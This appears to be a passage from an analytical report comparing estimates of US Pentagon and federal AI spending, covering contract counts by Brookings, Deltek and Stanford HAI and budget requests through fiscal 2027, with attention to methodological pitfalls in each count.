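### Why potential value grew so fast

The potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts had already risen about sixteenfold between the first and second Brookings counts, from $269 million to $4.3 billion, according to Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*. Obligations grew much more slowly, rising from $261 million to $675 million across all agencies. TIME put the Pentagon's part at $190 million in the first count and $557 million in the second, about a threefold increase.

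Most of the difference comes from 251 new contracts on which agencies had not yet obligated any money. Larson and colleagues found that 226 of them had a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 had a ceiling of $30 million each. These ceilings total $4.1 billion, about 91 percent of the potential value for all agencies. Without them, potential value would have risen only from $355 million to about $420 million. Larson and colleagues suspect that contracting officials set the ceilings at the largest amount they had authority to sign, so that the contracts would be ready for future orders.

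Obligations for all agencies fell as a share of potential value, from 74 percent in the first count to 15 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third. Most of the potential value in the 2026 count is in contracts that the government prices order by order, and it may never place many of those orders.

### Problems with comparing the three counts

According to the 2026 report, the first count covers October 2016 to January 2022, the second covers January 2022 to September 2023, and the third covers the two and a half years after that. Larson and colleagues instead wrote that the second count covers a single year ending in August 2023. Either way, the periods differ greatly in length, so the changes between counts are not annual growth rates.

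The second count also seems to be a running total. It includes 657 Pentagon contracts, but the researchers added only 489 new contracts across the government, so some of the 657 must come from the first count. The third count appears to include only new contracts, because NASA's number fell from 115 to 71 and a running total would not normally fall.

If the dollar figures work the same way, agencies obligated about $414 million of new money in the second period, or between $250 million and $414 million a year, depending on which dates are right. The $7.2 billion in the third period comes to about $2.9 billion a year, which is 7 to 12 times as much. Brookings reports nearly elevenfold growth in obligations. Correcting for the length of the periods makes that figure less precise but still shows a large increase.

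Much of this growth came from larger contracts. Average obligations per new contract rose from about $850,000 in the second period to $4.1 million in the third. A few big contracts that mention AI alongside other work could therefore account for a good part of the increase. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* lists MITRE, Palantir, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC among the vendors that dominate total contract value. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and its contracts could easily cover much more than AI.

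The first count is uncertain too. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, which originally reported it, covered 663 contracts, but both later reports give 472. The researchers do not explain the difference in any of the three reports. Missing data may be part of the reason, since only 504 of the 663 contracts had a dollar value, but that is still 32 more than 472.

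The dollar figures for the first count also changed. The original report put spending in one category, professional and technical services, at over $1 billion, with 87 percent of it at the Pentagon. Larson and colleagues later put the potential value of the entire first count at $355 million. If the original figure was right and also measured potential value, the potential value of the Pentagon's contracts rose at most about fivefold by the second count, rather than sixteenfold.

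The first count may also include contracts unrelated to AI. The three vendors with the most contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences, which suggests the search matched company names. AI Solutions alone had 69 of the 472 contracts. Most of its work was for NASA, so this error probably affects the Pentagon's figures less than the overall total.

Some published growth figures are wrong. The Pentagon's potential contract value in the 2026 count was 21 times the previous figure, a rise of about 2,000 percent, but Brookings reported an increase of 1,605 percent. In a later article, Brookings reported that obligations for all agencies rose from $355 million to $7.2 billion, but the $355 million was the potential value in the first count. The correct starting figure is $675 million.

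### Steadier spending through 2024

Two other groups used FPDS data to count AI contracts and found little growth through 2024. One is Deltek, which sells software and market intelligence to government contractors. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts federal AI obligations at $5.6 billion over the three fiscal years. The Pentagon accounted for $4.0 billion, and its annual obligations grew by 1 percent over the period. Total obligations peaked in fiscal 2023 because of extra orders under certain contracts, especially two at the Pentagon.

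Deltek calls the analysis preliminary and doesn't state how it chose the contracts. Agencies made $3.5 billion of the purchases, more than 60 percent, through Alliant 2, a government-wide contract for information technology services. Large technology orders often combine many kinds of work, so Deltek's total may include a lot of non-AI spending.

The other count is in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It includes obligations only after AI first appeared in an award's records, so that earlier, unrelated work is not counted as AI spending. It also includes other transaction agreements (OTAs). Contracts and OTAs for all agencies came to $810 million in 2024, and the Pentagon's share was 74.1 percent, or about $600 million. The Pentagon also accounted for about 2 percent of that year's $5.05 billion in AI grants, which adds roughly $110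 million.

The differences between Stanford HAI's cumulative totals put contracts and OTAs at about $770 million in 2021, $650 million in 2022 and $850 million in 2023. Spending peaked in 2023, as it did in Deltek's count, but neither group found a surge. Deltek's total for the three years is about 2.4 times Stanford HAI's, so the two groups disagree widely about which contracts to include.

Hays also found modest growth, counting about $670 million in AI contracts that the Pentagon awarded to nearly 323 companies in the roughly two years after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, about 20 percent more than in 2021 and 2022. Another 83 contracts for generative AI work had ceilings of $4 million to $60 million each, but the amounts depended on future orders.

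These counts suggest that Brookings initially missed a lot of AI spending. Its search found about $414 million in new obligations for the second period, while Stanford HAI found $1.5 billion for 2022 and 2023. In the third period, the Brookings figure of $2.9 billion a year was more than three times Stanford HAI's figure for 2024. Some of the growth in the Brookings figures is probably real, but some may have come from contracting offices mentioning AI more often. Deltek's and Stanford HAI's counts stop in 2024, so they don't measure how much spending rose afterward.

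### What the Pentagon requests for AI

The Pentagon's budget requests for AI give another measure. A defense official who questioned the Brookings count told TIME that the department had requested $874 million for AI research, development and testing in fiscal 2022 and $1.8 billion in fiscal 2024. The 2022 request alone exceeded the $557 million in Pentagon obligations that Brookings had found over several years. This supports the view that Brookings missed a lot, but it doesn't show how much, because requests and contract obligations measure different things.

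For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon again requested $1.8 billion for AI. According to C4ISRNET (2024), it requested another $1.4 billion for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), an effort to connect the military's forces and data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. When DefenseScoop (2024) asked which programs the $1.8 billion covered, officials could not immediately list them all. Pentagon comptroller Mike McCord told reporters that AI was part of "so many things" that the spending was hard to break down in detail.

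Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) gives a figure almost 12 times as large for the same year, $20.9 billion. Deltek searched the research and procurement requests for keywords and added up the full cost of every program it identified. Deltek warns that many of these programs use AI only in part and that it cannot separate the AI money using the budget data.

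The method also makes the trend hard to interpret. Deltek's total for fiscal 2025 was $2.4 billion lower than for fiscal 2023, even though the number of AI-related programs had grown. The biggest cuts were in programs such as Army missile defense integration, where much of the money may have paid for other technology, so the Pentagon could have increased its AI work while the total fell.

Deltek's figure of $20.9 billion leaves out the operations and maintenance budget, so the Pentagon's planned AI spending could be higher. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that military commands buy most of their AI software with operations and maintenance money. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software and would benefit from more funding for it.

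The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request was the first to present autonomy as its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) lists $13.4 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", including $9.4 billion for aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater systems and $210 million for ground systems. The Pentagon spread the money across 348 budget lines (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). The category is a poor measure of AI spending because it includes the cost of the vehicles, and a drone that a person flies by remote control may use little AI.

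### The fiscal 2027 request

The Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2027 is far larger than earlier ones. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) puts it at $58.5 billion, including CJADC2. Of that, $46.0 billion is for an "AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure. Another $6.8 billion is for putting AI into military systems and office work, $2.3 billion is for the Maven Smart System and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion is for AI research.

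The AI Arsenal money would pay for government-owned computing, regional computing centers and portable units for use in the field, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Intelligence agencies would also use the infrastructure. The department describes the money as a multi-year investment, so counting the whole sum as one year's AI spending would be misleading.

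Congress might not provide the $46.0 billion, which is part of a $350 billion request for "mandatory" money. Congress would have to approve that money in a separate bill outside the annual appropriations process. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed AI and drones among the priorities the Pentagon wanted to fund this way. In July 2026, Lackey reported that leading Republican appropriators doubted the bill would pass.

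Without the AI Arsenal, the AI and CJADC2 request is $12.5 billion. That is still nearly four times the $3.2 billion requested in fiscal 2025, but the Pentagon may not have counted the same programs in both years.

The autonomy request depends heavily on the same bill. The Pentagon requested $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, including $39.2 billion in mandatory money for the Drone Dominance program. The remaining $14.8 billion is only about 10 percent more than the previous year's request, which also included some mandatory money.

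Two other figures cover much of the same money as the $54.0 billion. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) gives $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, including $14.4 billion for defenses against drones, which the $54.0 billion leaves out. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a request of up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Most of the request is probably also Drone Dominance money, so adding the three figures would count the same dollars up to three times.

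### Which figures can be compared

The amounts below are for the Pentagon alone unless the table shows otherwise.

| Source | Years | Measure | Selection rule | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues, first count | October 2016 to January 2022 | Potential value | AI term in description | $269 million |
| Larson and colleagues, second count | Probably a running total to August or September 2023 | Potential value | AI term in description | $4.3 billion |
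| Brookings, third count | September 2023 to March 2026 | Potential value | AI term in description | $90.7 billion |
| Brookings, third count | September 2023 to March 2026 | Obligations, all agencies | AI term in description | $7.2 billion |
| Hays | About two years to October 2024 | Contract awards | Contracts for AI work | $670 million |
| Deltek, contracts | Fiscal 2022–2024 | Obligations | Not stated | $4.0 billion |
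| Stanford HAI | 2024 | Obligations, including OTAs | Money obligated after AI first appears | $600 million |
| C4ISRNET | Fiscal 2025 | Budget request | Pentagon's own AI total | $1.8 billion |
| Deltek, budget | Fiscal 2025 | Budget request | Full cost of programs with AI keywords | $20.9 billion |
| Department of Defense | Fiscal 2026 | Budget request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion |
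| Department of War | Fiscal 2027 | Budget request | AI and CJADC2 | $58.5 billion |
| Department of War | Fiscal 2027 | Budget request | Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion |

The safest comparisons are between years within Deltek's contract count or within Stanford HAI's, because each group presumably used the same rule each year. The two autonomy requests are also reasonably comparable if the Drone Dominance money is kept separate. Comparing Deltek's $20.9 billion with the Pentagon's $1.8 billion is useful only for showing how much the result depends on whether an analyst counts whole programs.

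Through 2024, identifiable AI contracts were a very small part of defense contracting. Deltek's $4.0 billion averages about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of the $456.2 billion in defense contract obligations for fiscal 2023. Even if Deltek missed two-thirds of the money, the share would still be below 1 percent. This comparison applies only to unclassified prime contracts.

Obligations probably rose substantially after 2024, but almost all the evidence for the size of the increase comes from Brookings. Deltek or Stanford HAI could test it by applying the same rules to contracts from 2025 and 2026.
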